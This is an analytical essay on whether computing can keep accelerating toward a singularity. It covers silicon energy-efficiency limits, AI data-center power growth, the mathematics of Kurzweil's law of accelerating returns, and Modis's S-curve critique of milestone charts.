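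The comparison greatly overstates the remaining room for improvement, because a single operation erases many bits. Multiplying two numbers takes a network of simple gates, and most gates lose information. An AND gate turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, counted 16 AND gates and 12 adders, or roughly 300 transistors, in a very lean 4-bit multiplier. If a tenth of the transistors switch during each operation, as is typical, there are 30 switches per operation. Real chips also need control circuits, so the estimate ranges from 30 to 3,000 switches.

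Each switch must also use much more than the Landauer minimum. Thermal noise carries a bit over an energy barrier of height $E$ with a probability of about $e^{-E/kT}$ per attempt. At $E = kT \ln 2$ this probability is one half, so the stored bit would be useless. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable switch needs between $3 \times 10^{-20}$ and $10^{-18}$ joules. Multiplying this by the number of switches gives a minimum energy for one 4-bit operation of between 300 and a million times the Landauer limit.

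### The room left in silicon

A chip uses more energy to charge the wires between its transistors than to switch the transistors themselves, and the capacitance of a given length of wire has barely changed in fifteen years. Ho and colleagues included the energy for wires, drew values for all the uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges, and arrived at a ceiling of about $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction. Their central estimate left room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time.

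NVIDIA's chips have since come closer to the ceiling, but how much closer depends on the number format. The best NVIDIA chip of 2024 is about 130-fold short of it in 16-bit arithmetic, while the B300 is about 370-fold short in 4-bit arithmetic. The gaps differ because Ho and colleagues assumed that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, whereas on the B300 it needs about a sixth.

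These gaps amount to 7 to 8.5 doublings. If each doubling takes 2 to 2.6 years, ordinary silicon reaches its limit between about 2038 and 2047, a range that includes Kurzweil's date of 2045. The factor-of-five uncertainty moves either end of the range by roughly five years.

Koomey and colleagues had seen much more room for improvement. They cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who estimated in 1985 that the energy per computation could fall by a factor of $10^{11}$. By their trend line, engineers had achieved a factor of 40,000 by 2009, which left a factor of 2.5 million. Feynman estimated what physics allows for switching with electrons, while Ho and colleagues asked what chips of the present type could reach with their wires and control circuits included. The limit for present chips is the relevant one for extrapolating a trend in them.

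Reversible computing could get around both limits. A gate that keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs erases nothing, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for it. Engineers would also have to recover the electrical energy stored in transistors and wires, which present chips turn into heat at every switch. They can do this by charging and discharging the circuits gradually, which loses less energy to resistance, but each circuit then works more slowly, so a computer needs more of them to reach the same overall speed.

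Slower chips that save power do not make commercial sense at present, and will do so only if hardware becomes much cheaper or electricity much scarcer. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costing 30,000 dollars uses about 3,000 dollars' worth of electricity in five years. Their ceiling does not apply to reversible designs, which they left out of their estimate.

### Comparison with the brain

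The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a B300 draws as much power as 55 brains. How their efficiency compares depends on how many operations per second the brain is assumed to perform. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) uses $10^{18}$, or roughly 40,000 trillion per joule, which makes the brain about 3,000 times as efficient as the B300 in 4-bit arithmetic. With Kurzweil's figure of $10^{16}$, the brain is only about 40 times as efficient. The efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for silicon is about nine times the brain's efficiency on Kurzweil's figure, but only about a ninth of it on the higher one, so nobody knows whether ordinary chips can ever be as efficient as the brain.

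Energy efficiency matters less for dating human-level AI than for estimating how many such machines the world could power. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a B300 costs 11 cents an hour, or less than 30 cents with its share of cooling and other equipment. A machine could be hundreds of times less efficient than a brain and still cost less to run than a person's wages.

### When demand outgrows efficiency

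The power a system draws equals its speed divided by its efficiency. In the personal computer era, speed and efficiency grew at nearly the same rate, so a new PC needed about as much power as an old one, and total power consumption rose only because people bought more PCs.

AI supercomputers have broken this pattern. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency grew 1.34-fold a year, which implies that power grew 1.9-fold, close to the 2.0-fold they measured. The leading system drew 13 megawatts in 2019 and about 300 in March 2025. At that rate it would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint.

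The latest figures show the same gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI separately reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The two rates imply that efficiency rose about 43 percent a year, close to the trend for chips.

If the supply of electricity stopped growing, computing could grow only as fast as efficiency. A thousandfold increase takes 7.5 years at 2.5-fold a year and almost 24 years at 1.34-fold. A singularity date that depends on such an increase would be about 16 years later at the slower rate.

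Power cannot keep doubling every year for long. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts the world's average electricity consumption at somewhat more than 3,000 gigawatts, of which data centers of all kinds use around 1.5 percent. Seven annual doublings would bring the capacity of AI data centers alone to 3,840 gigawatts by the end of 2032, which is more than the whole world's current average consumption.

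Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, after growth of 12 percent a year since 2017, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts their 2025 use at about 485 terawatt-hours, as Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The agency projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026.

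That works out to growth of 16 percent a year for all data centers and perhaps 20 percent for AI. With efficiency gains of 40 percent a year, the world's total AI computing would grow about 1.7-fold a year and take 13 years to increase a thousandfold. A single developer's computing could grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the total.

The IEA expects slower growth mostly for practical reasons. Grid connections for data centers take a long time, and chip packaging, memory and power equipment are in short supply. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Chip designers have already adjusted, and Jouppi and colleagues write that performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of total cost because electricity for new data centers is so hard to get.

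In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) thinks that supply in the United States will probably keep up anyway. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can also pay extra for power. When a grid connection would take too long, they install their own gas turbines, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Grids also have spare capacity outside peak hours. If data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, with all the cuts at peak times, existing US grids could accommodate another 76 gigawatts. If no single power plant is large enough for a training run, developers can spread the run over several sites.

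Ostrovsky's argument is persuasive for the next few doublings, so energy is unlikely to rule out a date as early as 2029. The argument is much weaker for the 2040s, because power would have to stop doubling every year long before then and ordinary silicon might have little efficiency left to gain. Growth close to the recent pace would then need a different kind of hardware.

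## What does Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns claim?

Kurzweil's law predicts that computing power per dollar will grow faster than exponentially, because each generation of computers helps engineers design the next and because success attracts investment. Computing did speed up during the twentieth century in roughly the way he described. But a curve that becomes infinite around 2042 fits the speed-up about as well as his own, which stays finite, so the case for his curve depends heavily on his reasons for choosing it.

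### The parts of the law

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns claims that the order of an evolutionary process increases exponentially, because the process builds on its own increasing order and draws on the chaos around it for new options. He gave this version in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). In *The Six Epochs* (2005) he shortened it to "the inherent acceleration of the rate of evolution" and described technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He had gathered data on information technologies during the 1990s, as he recounts in *The Singularity is Near*, and set out the law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

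Kurzweil uses "order" to mean how well information fits a purpose, which in biology is survival. Nobody has a unit for this, so there is no way to check whether it has doubled. In practice he relies on what he calls the returns of the process, such as speed or cost-effectiveness, which are measurable.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil divided the law into several claims. Three of them matter for computing, and each could be true without the others:

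- People use the more capable methods from one stage of progress to create the next stage. His example is design software, which lets engineers use existing computers to develop new ones.
- As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.
- Every particular method follows an S-curve and eventually runs out. A new method, or "paradigm", then takes over and growth continues.

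Critics often object that exponential growth uses up its resources, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replied that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He thought neither the order nor the variety was likely to run short. He accepted that matter and energy limit computing, but expected it to stay well below that limit during this century.

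The claim about new methods depends on each successor arriving on time. In a 2002 piece for Edge, Kurzweil argued that the pressure to develop a replacement increases when engineers see the end of a method coming. That is a good reason to expect them to search for a replacement, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one before growth slows down. Kurzweil's only evidence that they would was the four changes of method that computing had already gone through.

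### Five paradigms and 49 machines

Kurzweil plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, measured in instructions per second per thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five kinds of technology.

| Technology | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical parts | Calculators for the 1890 US census |
| Relays (switches moved by electromagnets) | The British "Robinson" codebreaking machine |
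| Vacuum tubes | The computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS |
| Separate transistors | Machines for the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | Personal computers |

He described the Robinson as Turing's machine for breaking the Enigma code, but it attacked another German cipher, Lorenz. The mistake doesn't affect his argument that Moore's law covers only the last row. If price-performance was already growing exponentially before there were any chips, it might go on growing after chips stop improving. Koomey's data on energy efficiency, which start with vacuum tubes, support the point about the past. Kurzweil also cited magnetic disks in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*. Their capacity had doubled every year, although storing data magnetically involves different physics from shrinking transistors.

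On a logarithmic plot, the 49 machines formed a line that curved upward, though Kurzweil had expected a straight one. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil's explanation of Moore's law also leads to a doubling every year. He wrote that every two years twice as many transistors fit on a chip, and that the circuits run twice as fast because electrons travel a shorter distance, which makes a fourfold gain. This overstates the gain, because under Dennard scaling a chip with twice as many transistors runs only about 40 percent faster. The gain in two years is therefore 2.8-fold, and the doubling time is 16 months.

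Kurzweil also wrote that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per thousand dollars, and that by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day. This is no evidence that the growth rate itself was rising, because any exponential with a constant growth rate will eventually add in a day what it first took decades to reach.

Kurzweil's argument did not depend on Moore's law continuing. He expected it to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. He thought three-dimensional circuits would follow as the sixth paradigm, since chips are flat while the brain uses all three dimensions. In the 2002 piece, he put the change ten or fifteen years away. He was especially hopeful about carbon nanotubes and estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. His other candidates included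 optical, DNA and quantum computing.

Three-dimensional circuits fit more components into the same area, but stacking layers does not reduce the energy that each operation needs. A thicker chip therefore has to shed more heat through much the same surface.

### From feedback to a double exponential

Kurzweil also expressed the law as a small mathematical model. Let $V$ be computing power per dollar and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

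$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Substituting the left equation into the right one gives $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$. The solution is an ordinary exponential, $W = W_0 e^{c_1 c_2 t}$, with a doubling time of $\ln 2/(c_1 c_2)$.

The feedback is sufficient but not necessary for exponential growth. Sandberg describes a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which people add to knowledge at a steady pace, without help from computers, and each addition multiplies computing power by the same factor. Knowledge then grows linearly ($W = t$) and computing power exponentially ($V = e^t$). A straight line on a logarithmic plot is therefore no evidence that computers speed up their own development.

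To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil added spending on computing, $N$, and assumed that it grows exponentially at a rate $k$, so that $N = c_3 e^{kt}$. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is spending multiplied by power per dollar:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c\,e^{kt}\, W, \qquad c = c_1 c_2 c_3$$

Dividing by $W$ gives the growth rate of knowledge, $c\,e^{kt}$, which itself rises exponentially. Adding up this growth rate from time 0 to $t$ gives the logarithm of $W/W_0$, so

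$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{c}{k}\left(e^{kt} - 1\right)\right]$$

This is a true double exponential, so it stays finite at every date.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil gave a different formula for the solution, a constant times $(C_3^{\,C_6 t})^{C_7 t}$, and called it a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals $C_3^{\,C_6 C_7 t^2}$, which has the form $\exp(Ct^2)$. Its growth rate is $2Ct$, which rises by the same amount every year instead of by the same factor. The formula doesn't solve the equation and isn't a double exponential. Sandberg repeated this form in his survey and also called it a double exponential.

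Kurzweil corrected the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The error did not affect his forecasts, because he took them from a true double exponential curve fitted to the data.

### The fitted curve

Let $S$ be the number of calculations per second (cps) that a thousand dollars buys. Kurzweil fitted this formula to the machines of the twentieth century:

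$$S = 10^{\,6 \,\times\, 3.4^{(\text{year} - 1900)/100} \;-\; 11}$$

For the year 2000 the exponent is $6 \times 3.4 - 11 = 9.4$, so a thousand dollars buys about 2.5 billion cps. For 1900 the exponent is $-5$, so the same amount buys one calculation every 28 hours. The doubling times in the table follow from the slope of the curve at each date.

| Year | cps per thousand dollars | Doubling time |
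|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2050 | $4 \times 10^{26}$ | 8 months |
| 2100 | $2 \times 10^{58}$ | 4 months |

The formula agrees well with two of the three doubling times Kurzweil read from the plot. It gives an average of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966. But it does not give a doubling time of one year until about 2015, whereas Kurzweil stated that computing power was already doubling every year in 2001.

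Because of the bend, Kurzweil's curve is about eight times higher by 2023 than a plain exponential that keeps the growth rate of the year 2000, and almost 6,000 times higher by 2045.

The formula fits the model's equation but not its explanation. Matching the formula to the equation gives $k = \ln(3.4)/100$, which means that spending grows by 1.2 percent a year, or 3.4-fold in a century. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil estimated that about a trillion dollars a year went into computation. If spending had reached that level by growing 1.2 percent a year, the world would have spent almost 300 billion dollars on computing in 1900, when the whole industry consisted of a few makers of adding and tabulating machines.

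Actual spending must have grown far faster. If spending drives progress, each additional dollar must have contributed much less than the one before, but the model does not include diminishing returns. The formula summarizes how computers improved reasonably well, but its good fit does not confirm the mechanism Kurzweil proposed.

Kurzweil also assumed that the values after 2000 refer to the simple operations of a neural network, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations. He estimated this difference at about six years of progress. Yet the formula has no hundredfold jump in 2000, and the milestones in his essay lie on the smooth, unadjusted curve. A later computer could therefore fall short of the curve by a factor of 100 in conventional calculations and still be on schedule in neural-network operations. Anyone checking the forecast has to decide which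 to count.

Kurzweil thought that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every ten years, much faster than the growth rate of computing, which doubles every 57 years on his fitted curve. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure comes from applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearly 15,000 years. The 49 machines don't support the ten-year figure, so evidence for it has to come from the history of technology.

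### Why the model stays finite

In Kurzweil's model, spending on computing grows on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to computers. Sandberg saw no reason for this, since knowledge presumably makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computing. If knowledge increased spending in this way, he argued, the model would reach infinity at a finite date.

The objection is even stronger when one compares the model with Kurzweil's own description of the law. In words, he claimed that people invest more because computing has become more cost-effective. That is a feedback from $V$ to $N$, and the equation for $N$ leaves it out. Suppose that spending is proportional to knowledge. Then $dW/dt$ is proportional to $W^2$, and with a new constant $b$,

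$$\frac{dW}{dt} = b\,W^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = \frac{W_0}{1 - b W_0 t}$$

which becomes infinite at $t = 1/(bW_0)$. This is the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster fitted to human population.

A much weaker feedback has the same result, only later. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec studied growth in proportion to a power of $x$ slightly above 1:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{1 + 1/n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \left(\frac{n}{n - t}\right)^{n}$$

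The curve reaches infinity at $t = 1$ with an exponent of 2, at $t = 10$ with an exponent of 1.1, and at $t = 100$ with an exponent of 1.01. The infinity disappears only when the exponent falls to exactly 1, where the curve is an ordinary exponential.

Sandberg slightly overstated the case when he wrote that any positive feedback would produce an infinity. In his own example, $dx/dt = x(1 + \ln x)$, growth is faster than proportional only by a logarithm, and the solution, $\exp(e^t - 1)$, is a double exponential that stays finite. If the logarithm is squared, giving $dx/dt = x(1 + (\ln x)^2)$, the solution becomes $\exp(\tan t)$, which is infinite at $t = \pi/2$. Kurzweil's curve is close to the boundary between growth that stays finite and growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

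Twentieth-century data cannot show on which side of the boundary computing lies. Consider a hyperbolic curve with the same values as Kurzweil's in 1900 and 2000 and the same 3.4-fold rise in the growth rate between them:

$$S = 10^{-5}\left(\frac{141.7}{2041.7 - \text{year}}\right)^{27.1}$$

Price-performance rose by more than fourteen powers of ten over the century, yet the two curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.6. The hyperbola's doubling time averages 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950 and 2.1 years from 1950 to 1966. In 2000 it is 1.1 years, which is closer to Kurzweil's reading of one year than his own formula is. The hyperbola becomes infinite in late 2041 and requires only slight feedback, with an exponent of 1.037.

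Kurzweil knew that such models were possible. In the appendix he showed that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. He preferred the double exponential because it matched the trends to date and because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy are apparently finite. The data match the hyperbola about equally well, so only the second reason favors the double exponential.

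Finite resources rule out the double exponential as well, so real growth must eventually leave either curve. They do not determine which curve it follows until then. By Kurzweil's formula, a thousand-dollar computer in 2100 would perform more than 100 million calculations per second for every atom in the Earth. This also contradicts his expectation that computing would stay well below the physical limits during this century.

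Kurzweil also tried to derive the logarithm from the value of networks. If a network has $n$ users, he argued, its value to each of them grows like $\log n$, since the internet does not become twice as useful to one person when it doubles in size. The total value is then proportional to $n \log n$. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed $n^2$. Kurzweil replaced $n$ with $W$ and arrived at $dW/dt = W + W \ln W$, which has a double exponential solution. With Metcalfe's formula, the same step would give $W^2$, and $W$ would become infinite in a finite time.

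Kurzweil's estimate of a network's value is more plausible than Metcalfe's, but he gave no reason why the same formula should describe both how much people benefit from a network and how fast engineers learn to build better computers.

His assumption that computing power is merely proportional to knowledge has a similar weakness. Kurzweil called it conservative because the effects of independent innovations multiply. For example, if a faster circuit and a better processor design each double speed, together they quadruple it. If he is right, power grows exponentially with knowledge. As long as knowledge also grows at a rate proportional to power, the model then reaches infinity at a finite date, even with constant spending. The assumption therefore determines whether the result is finite, so it can't simply be described as conservative.

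### The 2024 version

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil stated the law more narrowly, writing that information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage. He still expected new technologies to take over when transistors reach their physical limits.

This statement no longer includes the double exponential. Kurzweil presented a chart of the best price-performance from 1939 to 2023 and described the trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. He put the current doubling time at about sixteen months, while the formula from 2001 gives eleven months for 2023.

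Other figures in the book still suggest some acceleration. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and 1.6 trillion times as much as in 1959. If both figures are in constant dollars, the doubling time fell from 1.7 years between 1959 and 2005 to 1.3 years after 2005. On the 2001 curve, it would have fallen from 1.5 years to 1.0.

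## Does history show a general acceleration or a series of S-curves?

Technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but the historical record does not show a regular law of acceleration. Kurzweil's main evidence for such a law is a chart of milestones, and anyone who remembers recent events better than old ones would produce much the same chart. His critic Theodore Modis argues that every exponential trend is the beginning of an S-curve. That is probably true in the long run, but Modis has set several of the curves' ceilings far too low.

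### Kurzweil's milestone chart

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted major events in the history of life and technology to show that acceleration extends beyond computing. The horizontal axis gives the time from each event to the present, and the vertical axis gives the wait until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

The data came from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), which merged 302 dates from thirteen lists of turning points since the big bang into 28 milestones. The wait from one milestone to the next is usually about half the time left until the year 2000. Chimpanzees and humans diverged 5.1 million years ago, for example, and the first stone tools followed 2.9 million years later. The list places modern physics and the automobile 100 years before 2000, and the transistor and the discovery of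 DNA's structure 50 years before.

If the wait is always a fraction $c$ of the time remaining until a date $T$, then the number of milestones per year is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{c\,(T - t)}$$

This is hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at $T$. $T$ is just the date from which the maker of the chart counts backward. The rate doubles whenever the remaining time halves, which takes a thousand years starting 2,000 years before $T$ but only ten years starting 20 years before $T$.

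Kurzweil's statement that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade can therefore describe only the most recent stretch of the line. If the doubling time had always been ten years, a paradigm shift that took five years in 2001 would have taken about 5,000 years in 1901, which is absurd. Kurzweil did write that the rate was "currently" doubling every decade and that the acceleration was itself speeding up. But he held the ten-year figure fixed for the next hundred years when he forecast 20,000 years of progress for this century, and the chart gives no reason to do that.

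The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. Kurzweil replied by email that one cannot extend a line on such a plot, because its logarithmic axis measures time before the present and so cannot reach into the future. He said the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past. For forecasting he preferred an ordinary time axis, and he pointed to his chart of how quickly people adopted communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone.

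Kurzweil's reply is mathematically correct, but it leaves the ten-year doubling unsupported by the milestones. Adoption times measure how fast people take up an invention, not how often inventors produce an important one. In Edge, Kurzweil admitted that the rate of paradigm shifts is "harder to measure" than computing power, though he thought the trend held regardless of disputes over details.

### Memory and the lists

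If historians list as many events between 10 and 100 years ago as between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, the gaps between listed events are proportional to the events' age. The plot is then a straight line even if important events have always happened at a steady pace.

Modis thought that fading memory alone might explain the whole pattern in his own data. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and Modis wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

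Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly wrongly thought that any log-log plot shows a singularity at the present and that exponential growth appears on it as a straight line. Evenly spaced events would give a horizontal line, and exponential acceleration would give a curve.

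His conclusion is still mostly right. Fading memory would have affected Franklin's list as it affects ours. Twenty of Modis's 28 milestones are at least 11,000 years old, so moving the present back by 200 years changes their ages by less than 2 percent. Most of the line would look the same in 1800 as in 2000, and only the last few points could show that our time is special.

Those last few points depend heavily on Modis's judgment. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complained that Kurzweil had presented fifteen lists as independent when only twelve were. Of the other three, one was Modis's own, one came from the biochemist Paul Boyer without dates, which Modis filled in, and one was an average of thirteen of the other lists. Among the twelve independent lists, only the astronomer Carl Sagan's reached into the twentieth century, and it compressed the history of the universe into one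 calendar year, so that a second stands for almost 500 years. The evidence for acceleration in the last century therefore comes almost entirely from events that Modis chose.

*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) found that the evolution of the cosmos slowed down for the first few billion years. If so, no single accelerating process runs from the big bang to the computer.

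### Modis's curve through the same data

Modis wanted to know whether the milestones would keep crowding together. He assumed that all of them were equally important, and he defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the wait until the next one. With equal importance $I$ and a wait of $\Delta T_i$, the change due to milestone $i$ is

$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

A wait half as long therefore counts as twice as much change. Modis plotted these values against the milestones' order instead of their dates. He fitted two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives the slope of a logistic. In the exponential fit, each wait is about 47 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. By Modis's calculation, this curve reached infinity in the early 2020s.

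The logistic fitted somewhat better than the exponential, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30. Each percentage is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the observed one if that curve were correct, not the probability that the curve is correct, and 30 percent is no reason to reject the exponential. Modis also favored the logistic because the last interval in the data, between the transistor and the internet, was 45 years, while the exponential fit gives only 29. He later called both arguments weak. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise notes that the data could be the first half of a logistic or a run-up to a singularity.

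After the internet, which Modis dated to 1995, the exponential curve put the next three milestones at 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic curve put the next one at 2033. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* about twenty years later, Modis reported that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared.

Then Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates it to 2023. The wait was therefore 28 years, compared with 13 predicted by the exponential curve and 38 by the logistic. The logistic forecast was closer, but it was still a decade too late, and Modis chose the milestone's date himself.

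He now expects the next milestone around 2050 and thinks the rate of change is at its peak. His data show no decline so far, and the slowdown appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve. On the 2026 list, which starts with the taming of fire, no gap between milestones is longer than the one before it, and the last three gaps are 46, 46 and 28 years.

### Two centuries of computing costs

The cost of computing is a better test than milestones, because nobody has to decide which events were important. Nordhaus (2007) traced this cost from 1850 to 2006 in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He assigned a speed of 1 to a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty.

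For the early machines he mostly compared addition times. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, for example, a clerk with an adding machine finished in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. For later computers he linked a series of broader performance tests. Over the whole period, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of seven trillion after adjusting for inflation.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) takes a similar approach to processor chips up to 2022. Both studies report logarithmic rates of decline, but Nordhaus used natural logarithms and Coyle and Hampton used base ten. The table converts both into the time the cost took to halve.

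| Hardware | Period | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Calculators and computers (Nordhaus) | 1850–1945 | no significant decline |
| | 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| | 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| | 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| | 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |
| General-purpose processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
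| | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| GPUs, 32-bit (Coyle and Hampton) | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |

Nordhaus found a sharp break around 1944, but in Kurzweil's fitted curve, price-performance doubles every 2.8 years on average between 1910 and 1950. The two results need not agree exactly, since Nordhaus included operating costs while Kurzweil divided speed by the price of the machine. Nordhaus also warned that the pre-1945 data may contain large errors.

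After the Second World War, the decline in the cost of computing gradually slowed for three decades, which Nordhaus could not explain, and then became much faster in the mid-1980s. Costs halved every 1.9 years between 1945 and 1980 and every 1.1 years after that, so Kurzweil was right that progress in computing accelerated during the twentieth century. But it accelerated in jumps with a long slowdown between them, rather than smoothly as a double exponential would.

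General-purpose processors have improved much more slowly since 2005. The figure of 21 years is an average over four tests, one of which showed computing becoming more expensive. Without that test, the average is about eight years. GPUs improved faster, although their progress also slowed. But the 32-bit measure leaves out the gains from shorter number formats.

### Progress outside computing

In his 2001 essay Kurzweil applied his law of accelerating returns to "all of technology", but aviation is a counterexample. Aircraft speeds rose for seventy years and then stopped rising. A Lockheed SR-71 set the speed record for crewed jet aircraft in 1976, and nobody has beaten it. The supersonic airliner Concorde left service in 2003 without a successor, and today's airliners cruise about as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Engineers could build faster ones, but few passengers would pay for the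 fuel.

Modis expected the same to happen to computers. He thought computing power would fall far short of Kurzweil's forecasts, mostly because people would stop wanting more of it, as they had stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. So far he has been wrong about demand, since AI developers have increased the computing power they use faster than chips have improved.

Cheaper computing has not led to a general acceleration of the economy either. Productivity growth slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s. Coyle and Hampton report that output per worker in Britain's information and communication sector grew less than half as fast in 2008–2019 as in 1998–2007. They conclude that productivity was not limited by computing power, and that companies more often lacked the skills and organization to use it.

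Kurzweil's 2024 version of the law covers only information technologies, so aircraft are not a counterexample to it. This narrower scope also means he can no longer cite a general acceleration of technology as evidence that computing will keep accelerating.

### Modis's S-curve argument

Modis's broader objection is that no real quantity grows exponentially forever. In his model, growth is proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what remains:

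$$\frac{dX}{dt} = aX\left(1 - \frac{X}{M}\right)$$

Rabbit populations in a fenced field, epidemics and the sales of new products all grow along a logistic curve with ceiling $M$. Kurzweil accepts that computing has physical limits, so he and Modis disagree mainly about how far away the ceiling is.

Modis tried to work out the distance from the moment when an S-curve visibly departs from an exponential. Let $E = Me^{a(t-t_0)}$ be the exponential that the logistic follows at first, and let $p = X/M$ be the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. From the formula for the logistic,

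$$e^{a(t-t_0)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{E}{X} = 1 + e^{a(t-t_0)}$$

so the exponential exceeds the logistic by

$$\frac{E - X}{X} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When a logistic S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the exponential curve that it resembled early on is 15 percent higher (0.13/0.87). Modis thought that most people would notice a gap of this size. If he was right, a trend that still looks exponential must be below 13 percent of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least 7.7 times the present level.

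This is only a minimum for the growth that remains. To get a maximum, Modis needed another premise, which he stated briefly in *There Will Be No Singularity*. He argued that a process that has reached less than 10 percent of its ceiling can't yet have a serious effect on society, and compared it to a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. Any exponential trend that already matters would therefore have only a seven- to ten-fold increase ahead of it.

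The case against a singularity depends on that 10 percent figure, which the history of computer chips contradicts. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, when personal computers and the internet had already changed how people worked. A single die of NVIDIA's Rubin has 168 billion, or 4,000 times as many, so the transistor count in 2000 was at most 0.025 percent of its ceiling.

The 15 percent threshold also assumes overly precise measurements. If the data scatter by a factor of two, a forecaster may not notice a gap until the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve, which happens halfway to the ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential could therefore be one doubling from its ceiling or a factor of a million below it.

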